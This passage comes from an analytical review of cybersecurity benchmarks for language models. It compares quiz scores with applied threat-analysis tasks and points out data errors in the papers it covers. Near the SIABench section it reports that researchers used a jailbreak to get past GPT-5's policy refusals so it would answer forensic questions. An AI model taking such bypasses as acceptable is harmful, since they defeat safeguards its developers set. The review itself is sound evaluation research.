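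The profile scores have a more serious problem. Three of the six averages for o3-mini and the fine-tuned GPT-4o match to three decimal places, and the other three differ by 0.001. On root causes, the same two models differ by between 0.1 and 0.3 on every criterion. Two different models are very unlikely to match so closely by chance. A gap of 0.001 shouldn't be possible if each average covers 412 whole-number scores, because changing one score by one point moves the average by about 0.0024.

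Most likely, someone scored the same set of profiles twice or mixed up the results. Chen and colleagues cite threat-actor profiles as the task where fine-tuning helped most clearly, but if the fine-tuned model's figures are really o3-mini's, they lose their best evidence for that claim. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini did score higher than plain GPT-4o, a larger model, which is some support for it. A direct comparison would need scores for GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning.

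### Adding search, databases and expert feedback

Chen and colleagues don't expect a model to do this job alone. Their team uses the Threat Research Agent, a scaffold (software around a model that gives it tools and takes it through many steps). It works as follows:

1. The model reads the first article and writes search queries.
2. The agent collects pages from Bing, Google and the company's own databases.
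3. One model call removes links that have nothing to do with the incident, and another assesses the pages that remain.
4. The model writes a draft with citations.
5. Automated checkers compare the technical details with outside sources such as VirusTotal, a service that gathers verdicts on files and web addresses from many security products.
6. Experts correct the draft, and the team uses their comments to improve the agent's instructions.

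The check against VirusTotal should catch an error like the commit ID, because the service would have no record of such a file. But a hash can also be missing because the malware is so new that nobody has submitted it. In a sample report about attacks on Ivanti's remote-access products, the agent listed four file hashes. VirusTotal confirmed one and had no record of the other three. The agent sensibly kept all four and marked which ones it had verified.

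With the agent, IoC precision rose by 1.9 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The extra checks increased GPT-4o's time for the whole task from about 10 minutes to 38. There are no recall figures here either, so we don't know how many genuine IoCs the checkers removed.

The agent made little difference to how well the models identified techniques. Precision rose by 1 to 7 points, but recall fell for all four models, and F1 changed by less than 0.01 in either direction. Looking up a technique code in a database can show that the code exists, but not that the article describes that technique.

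Cheng and colleagues got much larger gains by checking the mapping itself. Their software splits a report into the attacker's individual actions, finds supporting sentences for each action, and proposes several techniques that might match it. The model then compares those sentences with MITRE's definition of each proposed technique. These steps raised GPT-4o's precision to 82% and its recall to 96%. Without the final comparison, precision fell to 56%.

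The method doesn't suit every model, at least with the same settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 was 68% when it reasoned through the report in one pass and 62% with the added steps. Cheng and colleagues also built both the software and the 150-report test, so independent results would be useful. Still, GPT-4o's results suggest that much of its trouble with techniques came from having to do everything in one pass.

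The errors appear even in the sample reports that Chen and colleagues chose to show what their agent can do. One report is about a botnet of 13,000 hijacked MikroTik routers that sent emails with malicious ZIP files attached. The agent labeled the technique T1566.002, Spearphishing Link, but an attachment is T1566.001. Another report describes how attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server and tricked Windows into loading malicious files. ATT&CK has entries for both, but the agent listed only T1059, which covers running commands and scripts.

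The threat-actor profiles improved most. GPT-4o's average rose from 1.52 to 2.96, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's from 2.60 to 4.00. Averages for root causes, which were already high, rose by only about 0.1. This makes sense because articles often describe how an attack worked but include little about the attacker's history, which a search can supply. But Chen and colleagues didn't test the agent with one part removed, so we can't be sure that the search caused the improvement.

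Some of the analysts' comments are more informative than these averages. The agent's report on the MikroTik botnet included the fact that many of the routers shipped with an administrator account and a blank password, which one analyst had not noticed despite reading several articles about the botnet. For the Ivanti attacks, an analyst praised how well the agent had explained the uncertainty in the evidence about the attacker. In the Exchange case, an analyst complained that the agent had "pulled 'too much' in", and the printed profile does name more than a dozen hacking groups, aliases and clusters of activity.

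Chen and colleagues conclude from such comments that the agent can reach expert level. A few remarks from coworkers who use the tool aren't enough evidence for that. They show that the agent sometimes finds things an analyst has missed, which is a good reason to use it. To judge how reliable it is, we would need to know how many of its drafts the analysts corrected, and how heavily.

### Where the text and the tables disagree

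Several statements in the paper don't match its own tables:

| Statement in the text | Figures in the tables |
|---|---|
| The agent raised IoC precision by 26 points for all models | Gains of 1.9 to 5.3 points |
| It raised o3-mini's technique precision from 0.28 to 0.42 | From 0.35 to 0.42 |
| It raised the fine-tuned GPT-4o's technique precision from 0.24 to 0.31 | From 0.24 to 0.25 |
| It lifted profile scores for relevance, clarity and coherence consistently above 4.5 | Relevance never passes 4.23, and GPT-4o is below 4 on all three |
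| It saved GPT-4o about 70 seconds | True for techniques, but IoC extraction took 28 minutes longer |
| Without the agent, o3-mini had the lowest technique recall | The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had the lowest |
| On techniques, o3-mini used 1.3 times as many tokens as GPT-4o | It used 7% fewer |

The 26-point claim is probably a misplaced decimal point, since GPT-4o's gain was 2.56 points. The two claims about technique precision mix up the models. GPT-4o scored 0.28 without the agent and 0.31 with it. Chen and colleagues also attribute GPT-4o's low scores on profiles to "expert judges", but the judge was GPT-4o.

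These seem to be careless errors, but most of them make the agent look better than it is. A reader who relied on the text would think the agent had nearly eliminated false IoCs, when roughly one in ten of the items it listed with the best model was still wrong. The tables are more reliable than the text, except for the two near-identical columns of profile scores.

### One company, four older models and no human contestants

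The answer key reflects how one team works, since that team's analysts chose the articles, set the priorities and decided what a good profile contains. Some of their choices suit their employer. In the printed report on the Ivanti attacks, the only mitigation step is to use Microsoft Defender Vulnerability Management. Analysts elsewhere would probably have put Ivanti's own security update first. A model could do badly by this team's standards and still be useful to another team, or the reverse.

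The models are also old. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024 and o3-mini from early 2025. On the malware logs, the three models that Vasan and colleagues tested in 2026 had technique F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.72, nearly three times GPT-4o's 0.25 on CyberThreat-Eval. The inputs and answer keys differ too much to credit that whole difference to better models. Cheng and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving older and newer models the same reports and prompt. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.58 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 0.65, a much smaller improvement.

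Most importantly for any comparison with CyberMetric, no person took this test. The experts wrote the answers and reviewed some of the grading, so to get human scores, Chen and colleagues would have needed a second group of analysts who hadn't seen the key. With those scores, we would know whether 0.28 for technique precision or 3.9 for a threat-actor profile is far below what a professional achieves or close to it.

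## Whether the two results contradict each other

In their July 2026 survey of 74 papers on AI and open-source intelligence, Palmieri and colleagues argue that evaluation design determines the conclusion researchers reach. Their evidence is that GPT-4o beats security experts on the CyberMetric quiz, but no model does acceptable work on CyberThreat-Eval, which resembles real threat analysis.

The paper gives two different accounts of how these results relate. Its introduction says that CyberThreat-Eval shows the quiz finding to be "an artifact of evaluation design". It later says that the results "do not contradict" each other, because the quiz measures recall and the workflow test measures reasoning under uncertainty. If the quiz finding is an artefact, GPT-4o's lead over people should disappear in a more realistic test. If the tests measure different skills, the lead can be real and still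 be poor evidence that the model can do an analyst's job.

### The best version of the argument

The second claim is easier to defend. A test score is evidence about tasks that resemble the ones in the test. Picking one of four answers has little in common with triage, deep search or drafting. GPT-4o answered 96% of the quiz questions correctly, but only 28% of the ATT&CK techniques it listed in CyberThreat-Eval were right. A company would be making a mistake if it chose GPT-4o for its quiz score and let it label reports unsupervised.

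This argument would hold even if no human had taken either test. It supports Palmieri and colleagues' advice not to treat a benchmark score as proof that a model is ready for operational work.

They go further, though, and say that benchmark figures do not predict operational performance. Checking that would require comparing several models on both tests to see whether those with better quiz scores also did better on the workflow tasks. Only GPT-4o was in both studies, and we can't tell from one model whether the scores are correlated.

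### Errors in the survey

GPT-4o scored 91.25% on 2,000 questions. The 30 human volunteers answered only 80, and the reported mean of 72.24% is for the 19 who were experienced. Palmieri and colleagues instead report that 30 experts averaged 72.24% on the 2,000-question test, which would have taken each volunteer 17 to 25 hours at the pace of the experts in the study. Tihanyi and colleagues are partly responsible for the confusion about the number of experts, since they call all 30 participants "human experts" when they list their contributions.

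On the 80 questions that GPT-4o and the experienced group both answered, GPT-4o scored 96.25%. Its lead is therefore 24 points, not 19, or 21 points with the corrected human mean. The mistake understates GPT-4o's lead, so it doesn't help the survey's case.

The survey's errors about CyberThreat-Eval matter more. GPT-4o graded the models' narratives, but the survey reports that analysts did. It gives their criteria as factual accuracy, completeness of attribution, analysis of infrastructure, appropriate confidence and usefulness for action. None of GPT-4o's six criteria covered the last three. The mistake about who did the grading is understandable, because Chen and colleagues say in their task description that human experts evaluated the texts, and explain only later that a model did.

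It is harder to excuse Palmieri and colleagues for listing the wrong criteria. They say the models fell short at communicating confidence levels, among other things, but CyberThreat-Eval doesn't score how well models communicate confidence.

The survey's main finding about CyberThreat-Eval is that no model reached "analyst-acceptable" performance on complex attribution. Chen and colleagues don't appear to set any threshold for what analysts would accept. They describe the root-cause scores as "acceptable" on all six criteria, which suggests the opposite for that task. They also report that expert reviewers found some drafts accurate but sparse, and that analysts still had to put substantial effort into expanding and checking the models' work. That is a fair criticism of a one-line profile of a hacking group, but it is based on examples, and nobody counted how many of the 412 profiles an analyst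 would have accepted.

The survey also describes performance as adequate in triage and worse in each later stage, which doesn't match the results. When GPT-4o triaged articles from short summaries, it accepted 99% of the relevant ones, but only 36% of the articles it accepted were relevant, for an F1 of 0.53. Its precision on indicators of compromise, which belong to the final stage, was higher, at 0.82. Palmieri and colleagues support the word "adequate" with an F1 of 0.94 that GPT-4 achieved when sorting tweets, which is a different and probably easier task.

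Finally, they take the contrast as a warning that metrics based on word overlap can overestimate performance. They may be right about those metrics, but CyberMetric counts correct answers rather than measuring word overlap.

### Too many differences at once

Even with these errors corrected, the comparison can't show that the form of the question caused the difference in results. The two studies differ in almost everything:

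| | CyberMetric | CyberThreat-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer factual questions about security in general | Sort articles, search for evidence, extract labels and explain attacks |
| Material | A question and four options | A news article or a summary of one |
| Tools | None for people; unclear for GPT-4o | Web search in the deep search task |
| Metric | Share of correct answers | Precision, recall, useful pages found and grades from 1 to 5 |
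| Models | 25, from many developers | Four, all from OpenAI |
| People tested | 30 volunteers, two of them disqualified | None |
| Pass mark | None | None |

The entry for GPT-4o's tools is uncertain because Tihanyi and colleagues suggest that the model may have had help from a built-in Python tool or internet access. The volunteers were not supposed to have access to Python or the internet.

The two results don't contradict each other, because GPT-4o can do better than people on one test and still make many mistakes on another. CyberMetric supports the claim that GPT-4o answered more of its questions correctly than the volunteers did. CyberThreat-Eval supports the claim that GPT-4o made many mistakes on its threat analysis tasks. The most important difference between the studies is that CyberThreat-Eval didn't test any experts, so it doesn't show that experts are better than models at threat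 analysis.

The experts who wrote the answer key can't serve as the human comparison, because they would get full marks by definition. An analyst who hadn't seen the key might beat GPT-4o easily, or might lose to it by as much as the volunteers did on the quiz. Both outcomes are consistent with the two papers, so CyberThreat-Eval can't be used to explain away GPT-4o's lead on the quiz.

### The same models on both kinds of task

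A better way to find out whether quiz scores mislead is to give the same models a quiz and a set of applied tasks. Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024), in *CTIBench*, did this with five models. The quiz had 2,500 multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence. In the four applied tasks, the models had to:

- match a software flaw to its CWE category
- rate the flaw's severity
- list the ATT&CK techniques in a description of malware
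- name the group behind an attack, using a report from which the researchers had removed the names.

The results for one pair of models strongly support the survey's warning. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, beat GPT-3.5 on the quiz by 61.3% to 54.1% but lost to it on all four applied tasks. A company that chose between them by quiz score would have picked the model that was worse at the applied tasks. Llama 3 8B chose the right CWE category for 44.7% of flaws, compared with 67.2% for GPT-3.5. Its F1 on techniques was 0.16, compared with 0.31, and it named the right attacker in 14 of the 50 reports, compared with 22. Its severity ratings were further from the official ones.

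Quiz rank predicted applied rank better at the top of the table. GPT-4 came first on the quiz and first or joint first on three of the applied tasks. The applied tasks were also not always harder than the quiz. GPT-4 scored 71.0% on the quiz and 72.0% on CWE categories, and GPT-3.5 scored 13 points higher on the categories than on the quiz.

The same lead researchers later built a larger test with newer material. Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025), in *AthenaBench*, tested 12 models on a 3,000-question quiz and five applied tasks. The only task that CTIBench didn't already have was to recommend defences, by choosing the right set of mitigations from MITRE's catalogue for a described attack. These are the results for the eight models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with F1 scores for mitigations and accuracy for the rest:

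| Model | Quiz | ATT&CK technique | CWE category | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.0 | 76.0 | 71.6 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1 | 76.2 | 71.2 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 51.6 | 71.3 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.1 | 51.6 | 65.1 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4 | 78.7 | 35.8 | 63.1 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.6 | 19.4 | 54.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.7 | 11.8 | 48.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.7 | 5.6 | 45.4 | 4.8 |

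These models rank in almost the same order on the quiz as on the technique task. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.97 for techniques and 0.98 for mitigations. Correlations this high are hard to reconcile with Palmieri and colleagues' view that a knowledge benchmark provides "no reliable evidence" about applied work.

This may partly reflect the wide range of models on the list, from a small open model to one of the best models of 2025. Across such a range, stronger models tend to be better at everything. The quiz is much less useful for comparing models with similar quiz scores. GPT-4 and Qwen3 14B were 0.1 points apart on it, but GPT-4 identified nearly twice as many techniques. The quiz also makes the differences between models look small. The best and worst models in the table are 17 points apart on the quiz and 70 points apart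 on techniques.

The other reason is that these applied tasks are still very different from an analyst's job. For the technique task, GPT-5 turned entries in the ATT&CK catalogue into attack scenarios a few sentences long, each with one correct code. The model being tested didn't have to search for anything or decide whether an article was worth reading. AthenaBench therefore shows that quiz scores can predict performance on short applied problems, but not whether they predict performance in triage or deep search.

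### Why the percentages don't line up

GPT-5 scored 92.0% on the AthenaBench quiz and 39.0% when it had to name the attacker from a description of an attack. The two scores aren't on the same scale, so the 53-point gap doesn't measure how much the model loses when it moves from knowledge to real work. Guessing every answer would score about 20% on the five-option quiz and close to zero on the attacker-naming task. No people took either test, so we don't know whether 39.0% is a poor score or a very good one.

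Some attribution questions may not have a findable answer. Alam and colleagues allowed for this in CTIBench by marking the answers under two rules. Under the strict rule, the model had to name the right group or one of its aliases. Under the lenient rule, it also got credit for a plausible related group when the report didn't contain enough detail to identify the attacker. GPT-4 scored 52% under the strict rule and 86% under the lenient one.

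The change in marking reversed a ranking. GPT-3.5 beat Gemini 1.5 44% to 38% under the strict rule but lost 62% to 74% under the lenient one. These gaps are only three and six reports out of 50, so chance could account for much of them. Still, this is a cleaner example of evaluation design changing a conclusion than the one in the survey, because only the marking changed while the models, reports and answers stayed the same.

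Recall and reasoning are also hard to separate. GPT-4 named the right attacker in 18 of the 31 reports published before its training data ended, but in only 8 of the 19 published afterwards. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but Alam and colleagues reasonably suspect that the models partly remembered the older attacks, in which case this apparent test of reasoning also measured recall.

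### An experiment that changes only the format

To find out how much the question format matters, researchers would need to give the same people and models the same incidents in both formats. Attribution suits this because it can be tested in both. For each incident, each person and model would get the same report with the attacker's name removed. In one format they would choose from four named groups, and in the other they would write down the group and their reasons.

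Several details would matter:

1. The incidents should be more recent than the models' training data, and the analysts should not have worked on them.
2. Each analyst should see an incident in only one format, because the four options would give away the answer to the written version. Half the analysts would get a given incident as multiple choice and half as a written question. A model can do both if each attempt starts from scratch.
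3. People and models should have the same tools, or none.
4. The graders should not know who wrote an answer. A fixed layout and word limit would make it harder to recognise a model by its style.
5. The main score should be whether the answer names the right group, with aliases accepted, so that both formats produce the same kind of percentage. Graders could mark the reasons separately.

The quantity of interest is the change in the model's lead:

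format effect = (model − analysts, multiple choice) − (model − analysts, written)

Removing the answer options takes away the benefit of lucky guesses for humans and models alike, so a fall in the model's score alone does not show that multiple choice favoured it. The test is how much further the model's score falls than the human score. If the difference is close to zero, the format does not affect the comparison. If it is well above zero, multiple choice favours the model.

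Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 90% on multiple choice and 60% on written answers. Here are two possible results for the analysts:

| | Multiple choice | Written answers | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 60% | |
| Analysts, first case | 75% | 70% | From +15 to −10 |
| Analysts, second case | 75% | 55% | From +15 to +5 |

In the first case, the format effect is 25 points and the ranking reverses, so it would be fair to call the model's lead on the quiz an artefact of the format. In the second case, the effect is 10 points, so the quiz exaggerated the model's lead, but the model is still ahead.

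The model's scores are the same in both cases, so researchers who tested only the model would see a fall from 90% to 60% and could not tell which case they were in. Comparing GPT-4o's quiz score with its CyberThreat-Eval results has the same problem, and is harder still because the tasks and metrics also differ.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. With 60 incidents, the margin of error on a score of 60% is about 12 points, which is too wide to tell whether the model is ahead or behind. With 400 incidents, it is about 5 points, which should be enough to detect the 10-point deficit in the first case but not to be sure of the 5-point lead in the second. Twenty analysts answering 40 questions each could cover 400 incidents once in each format. That is half as many questions per person as the CyberMetric volunteers answered, although each question would take longer.

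## Answer options, question wording and report length

Existing studies cover parts of the experiment just described. Some compare questions with and without answer options. Others reword the questions or supply whole reports instead of excerpts. Each of these choices can change a score considerably, but not always in the expected direction.

### What the options give away

Suppose a question asks who exploited CVE-2026-21509 and lists four groups. A person who guesses at random has a one in four chance of picking the correct answer, APT28. Someone who knows that two of the other groups only deploy ransomware can eliminate both and has a one in two chance. Someone else might be unable to recall the name unprompted but recognise it in the list.

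A standard correction removes the average benefit of blind guessing. For questions with k options, one of them right,

corrected score = (score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A corrected score of 0 is what guessing would achieve, and 1 still means that every answer was right. On CyberMetric-80, the correction lowers weak scores much more than strong ones:

| | Score | Corrected score | GPT-4o's lead after correction, in points |
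|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.25% | 95.0% | |
| Best individual | 88.75% | 85.0% | 10.0 |
| Experienced participants | 75.33% | 67.1% | 27.9 |
| Participants with no experience | 46.53% | 28.7% | 66.3 |

Correcting for guessing on four-option questions makes every gap between scores a third larger, so it can't reverse a ranking. GPT-4o's lead over the experienced participants grows from 20.9 points to 27.9. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain why GPT-4o beat them.

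The formula doesn't correct for elimination. Suppose a person knows 60 answers out of 100 and can rule out two of the four options on each of the other 40. They will get about 20 of those right by guessing, for a total of 80%. The corrected score is 73%, which is above the 60% that they know.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reviews research on how language models use the answer options in multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues found that models often choose the least wrong option instead of recognising the right one. Chandak and colleagues found that the options themselves reveal a lot about the answer in many questions from well-known benchmarks. When Myrzakhan and colleagues removed the options, scores fell by about 25 points on average.

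### When several options can be right

Test builders can make guessing almost worthless by allowing any number of options to be right. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) does this with 588 questions about 45 real threat reports and 609 about malware logs. A model gets the mark only if it selects all the right options and no wrong ones. The researchers, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, had Llama models draft most of the questions and security experts check them.

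Suppose a question has six options and two are right. A guesser who picks a random number of options has a 1 in 6 chance of picking two, and then a 1 in 15 chance of picking the right pair. The overall chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 90, or 1.1%, compared with 25% on a four-option question with one right answer.

Deason and colleagues calculate that guessing would score between 1.7% and 2.9% on the threat report questions, with the upper figure coming from always picking two options. But 201 of the 588 questions have a single right option, so always guessing one option would score 5.7%. On the malware questions, the equivalent range is 0.6% to 4.3%.

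Six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 43% to 53% on the threat reports. Correcting for guessing would lower a score of 53% to 37% on an ordinary four-option quiz, but here it lowers it only to about 50%, even with the guesser who scores 5.7% as the baseline.

All-or-nothing marking also lowers scores, because one misjudged option makes the whole answer wrong. If a model judged each option correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all six options right on only 53% of questions (0.9^6).

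The malware scores were much lower, at 23% to 34%, but those questions have more options. With nine options, a model that judged each one correctly 89% of the time would score 35%. The best models may therefore have judged individual malware options almost as well as threat report options, although their scores on the two sets of questions were nearly 20 points apart.

CyberSOCEval is a useful intermediate step between a knowledge quiz and a workflow test. The model has to read real evidence, but each question specifies what to look for and lists the possible answers. Deason and colleagues accept that this format makes the test less realistic, and chose it because the results are easy to repeat and interpret. They also warn against using a score to predict how a model will perform in a particular security team.

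Models scored 5 to 10 points higher when they received the text of a report than when they received images of its pages. One question, however, depended on a picture of malicious QR codes. All six models answered it correctly from the page images, but only o3 did so from the text. When given both, only three of the six answered correctly.

### The same models in different formats

*CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on four kinds of task about protecting the encryption in internet-connected devices. The five leading models scored 97.1% to 98.6% on 209 multiple-choice questions, but 47.0% to 58.8% on 67 judgement questions, which ask whether a claim is true and why. Ten of the 11 models scored lowest on the judgement questions.

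One of the claims is that erasing an encryption key from memory immediately after use is enough to prevent a cold boot attack, in which someone reads keys from a device's memory chips just after cutting the power. This is false, and a model that calls it true scores zero. A model that calls it false must also cover four points to get full marks, one of which is that cooling the chips preserves their contents for longer.

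The models' verdicts were right 88.5% of the time, but a model that always answered "false" would be right 62.7% of the time, because that is the share of claims that are false. Using 62.7% in place of 1/k in the correction gives a corrected score of 69%.

Justifications for correct verdicts earned only 53.4% of the available marks, and models with more accurate verdicts didn't give better justifications. DeepSeek-V3 had the most accurate verdicts, at 97.0%, but its justifications for the correct ones scored 42.5%. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 82.1% of verdicts right, and its justifications for those scored 57.3%. A true-or-false test would have ranked V4-Pro well below V3, but with justifications included, V4-Pro scored higher, at 47.0% to V3's 41.2%.

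Each format had its own questions, so these results don't show that removing the options lowers a model's score by 40 points. An answer with two excellent reasons would also get only half marks if the grader was looking for four. No people took the test, and experts might have missed many of the same points. The five leading models scored 81.4% to 88.4% on tasks that asked for a written diagnosis of an engineering problem, so having to write an answer did not by itself lead to a low score.

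Gringras made a closer comparison by giving five models the same 220 questions with and without options. None of the tests was about cybersecurity, but the results show that options can also lower a score:

| Test | What a high score means | With options | Without options | Effect of options, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Broad general knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | +9.2 |
| AI factual recall | Knowledge of facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | +1.0 |
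| BBQ | Answers free of social stereotypes | 94.3% | 99.2% | −4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Few common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | −5.7 |
| Sycophancy | Little tendency to agree with the user regardless | 33.7% | 53.3% | −19.6 |

The test of facts about AI had only ten questions, so its result is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

Guessing could account for about half of the effect on MMLU, since correcting for it lowers the score from 85.4% to 80.5%. Three of the 50 MMLU questions also referred to the options, so they made little sense without them. Leaving these questions out cut the gap from 8.8 points to 6.0 in the half of the experiment where models answered directly. Recognition may therefore explain little of the effect.

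Answer options can lower a score by showing the model a tempting wrong answer. In the sycophancy test, one option is the answer the user wants to hear, which the model would otherwise have to come up with itself. Gringras suggests this explanation but didn't test it. An attribution question might have the same problem if its options included a group that uses similar methods to the correct one but is more famous.

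Removing the answer options also reversed a ranking. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% with options, but Claude Opus 4.6 won by 75.0% to 60.0% without them. Some of this change could come from the grading, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the others.

### Questions that contain part of the answer

Even a question without answer options can give the model hints. For example, "What are the attacker's two IP addresses?" reveals that there was an attack and that it came from two addresses. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such hints from SIABench, a test with 229 questions about 25 security incidents.

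The incidents come from free online exercises that people use to train as junior analysts. Each includes raw evidence, such as recorded network traffic, a copy of a computer's memory or a malicious file. The model runs forensic tools through a scaffold and answers one question at a time.

The researchers, from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, made three kinds of change to the wording:

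| Hint to remove | Original question, in short | Reworded question, in short |
|---|---|---|
| That something happened | Which IP address carried out the port scan? | Is there evidence of port scanning? If so, which address was responsible? |
| The technology involved | Which PowerShell script did the attacker use to steal credentials? | Is there evidence of credential theft? If so, did the attacker use a script? |
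| The number of answers | What are the attacker's two IP addresses? | Have any suspicious addresses contacted the server recently? |

They also dropped questions that required outside knowledge, such as the name of a ransomware family. To make it harder for models to recall published solutions, they paraphrased the incident descriptions, removed company names and gave the files neutral names.

Fourteen security professionals and researchers compared examples of the old and new questions. Most agreed that the new ones were closer to a real investigation, with average ratings of 3.2 to 3.4 out of 4.

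The new questions still contain hints. Anyone who reads "Is there evidence of port scanning?" knows to look for port scanning, in which an attacker tries many of a computer's connection points to see which are open. In a real incident, the analyst may have to decide what to look for. Jajodia and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their test reflects the work of a junior analyst who follows a senior colleague's questions.

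In one example of what the rewording changed, GPT-4o-mini was asked which address had carried out the port scan, and it named the computer that the attacker had scanned. When it was first asked whether there was any evidence of a scan, it ran a more suitable command and named the right address. Its reasoning was still weak, because it pointed to 6,365 connections made mainly to a single port, whereas a scan normally tries many.

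In the other example, the rewording made the question harder. The original asked for the address of a PHP file, a kind of web page, that the attacker had visited. Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the computer's memory for PHP addresses and found the right one. The new version mentioned only "a file", so the model searched for programs and compressed archives, found nothing useful and gave up.

Jajodia and colleagues don't report scores for the whole test with both wordings, so we can't tell whether the changes raised or lowered the average score. But the two examples show that a single detail in a question can determine which command a model runs and whether it finds the answer.

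### Newer models on the reworded questions

All 11 models answered the reworded questions. The first score below is the average share of questions that each model answered correctly per incident:

| Model | Questions correct | Incidents with every answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.7% | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.0% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 49.3% | 1 |
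| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.6% | 1 |
| o3-mini | 41.1% | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.5% | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.3% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 0 |

GPT-5 scored 23 percentage points higher on the questions than GPT-4o, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 11 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer model in each pair is from 2025 and the older one from 2024, and today's models would probably do better still.

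Most of the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4o to GPT-5 came from giving up less often. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the questions, often after four or five failed attempts, while GPT-5 gave up on only 0.4%. The share of wrong answers fell much less, from 19.2% to 14.9%. This is a mixed result for a security team, because an analyst can see when a model has given up but may not notice when an answer is wrong.

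GPT-5's score also depended on a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. The researchers used one because the model flagged some of the questions as violations of its usage policy. A security team that used GPT-5 without a jailbreak might have received more refusals.

All-or-nothing marking also partly explains the low number of fully solved incidents. An incident has about nine questions on average, and later ones often depend on earlier ones. For example, a model that can't extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic can't answer the questions about that PDF.

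Asking all of an incident's questions at once also lowered scores. On incidents involving network traffic, GPT-4o's score fell from 50.6% to 29.7%, and GPT-5's from 88.4% to 74.7%.

The models' training data may have included published solutions to the exercises. To check whether this mattered, Jajodia and colleagues used exercises published after the models' training ended and kept the original wording. GPT-4o answered 25 of 68 questions correctly in one set and 15 of 20 in another. It couldn't have memorised the answers to either set, so the choice of exercises seems to affect the score a great deal, and 25 incidents may be too few to give a stable one.

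SIABench also has 135 network alerts that a model must classify as real or false alarms. One set contains 30 false alarms and five real attacks. DeepSeek-Reasoner caught four of the five attacks and scored 85.7% on this set. A program that called every alert a false alarm would get the same score but miss all five attacks. GPT-5 also caught four attacks and scored 97.1%.

### Excerpts and whole reports

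Test builders can also make a task easier by removing the material around the answer. Mezzi and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which inputs averaged between 18 and 106 words and precision was 0.83 to 0.89. They give a precision of 0.76 on their own full reports, which averaged about 3,000 words.

This comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from length. The earlier studies used other models and data, and two of them date from 2020 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The 0.76 also appears to be an average over four kinds of label, and the results for each label are very different. These are the ranges for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, without worked examples:

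| What the model had to extract | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the attacker | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Attacker and start date of the campaign | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
| CVE identifiers of the exploited flaws | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Attack vector, or how the attackers got in | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |

For attacker names, precision on full reports was as high as in the studies of short texts. For flaws and attack vectors, the models found most of the right answers but added wrong ones, so precision was lower than recall. Mezzi and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up details of other attacks mentioned in the same report. One report about the group APT37 describes the attack vector as unknown in one place and as a link in a phishing email in another.

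Irrelevant but plausible details in a report may affect a model's score more than the report's length does. When Deason and colleagues cut their malware logs down to the essential fields, no model's score changed by a statistically significant amount, although the full logs were often around 128,000 tokens long. But much of what they cut was redundant, whereas a threat report can describe a second attack that a model could mistake for the right answer. To separate the effect of length from that of misleading details, researchers would need to test the same model on a relevant excerpt, the same excerpt with padding that doesn't suggest a wrong answer, and the full report.

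Having a report at all made a much bigger difference. With one, the models found 87% to 90% of the exploited flaws. When they had only a group's name and description and had to list from memory the flaws it had exploited, they found 6% to 17%. The second task is also broader, since it covers all of a group's campaigns.

One of the lowest scores in the study probably occurred because the models had not understood which labels the researchers wanted. The models had to classify each group as a criminal, nation-state actor or spy, and Gemini and Mistral were right only 2% of the time. Mezzi and colleagues interpret this as an almost complete lack of knowledge, but random guessing among three types would score about 33%, and the scores rose to 54% and 36% when the prompt included a few examples.

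Examples and fine-tuning had mixed effects on extraction. Examples raised GPT-4o's precision on flaws from 0.67 to 0.74 but lowered Gemini's precision on attacker names from 0.89 to 0.82. With fine-tuning, Gemini's F1 for attack vectors rose from 0.71 to 0.87, while its F1 for attacker names fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

The fine-tuning results for GPT-4o and Mistral are less trustworthy because the two models have identical precision, recall and F1 for all nine kinds of label in the main results. That is very unlikely to be chance, so someone may have entered one model's results twice. The conclusion that fine-tuning doesn't help may therefore come from two models instead of three.

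### Repeated runs and confidence

When Mezzi and colleagues repeated the extraction tests, the average scores varied little, with no range wider than 0.03. But an average can stay the same while individual answers change. The researchers worry that an analyst could ask the same question twice and get two different flaws to patch. To measure that risk, they would need to show how often all ten answers about the same report matched.

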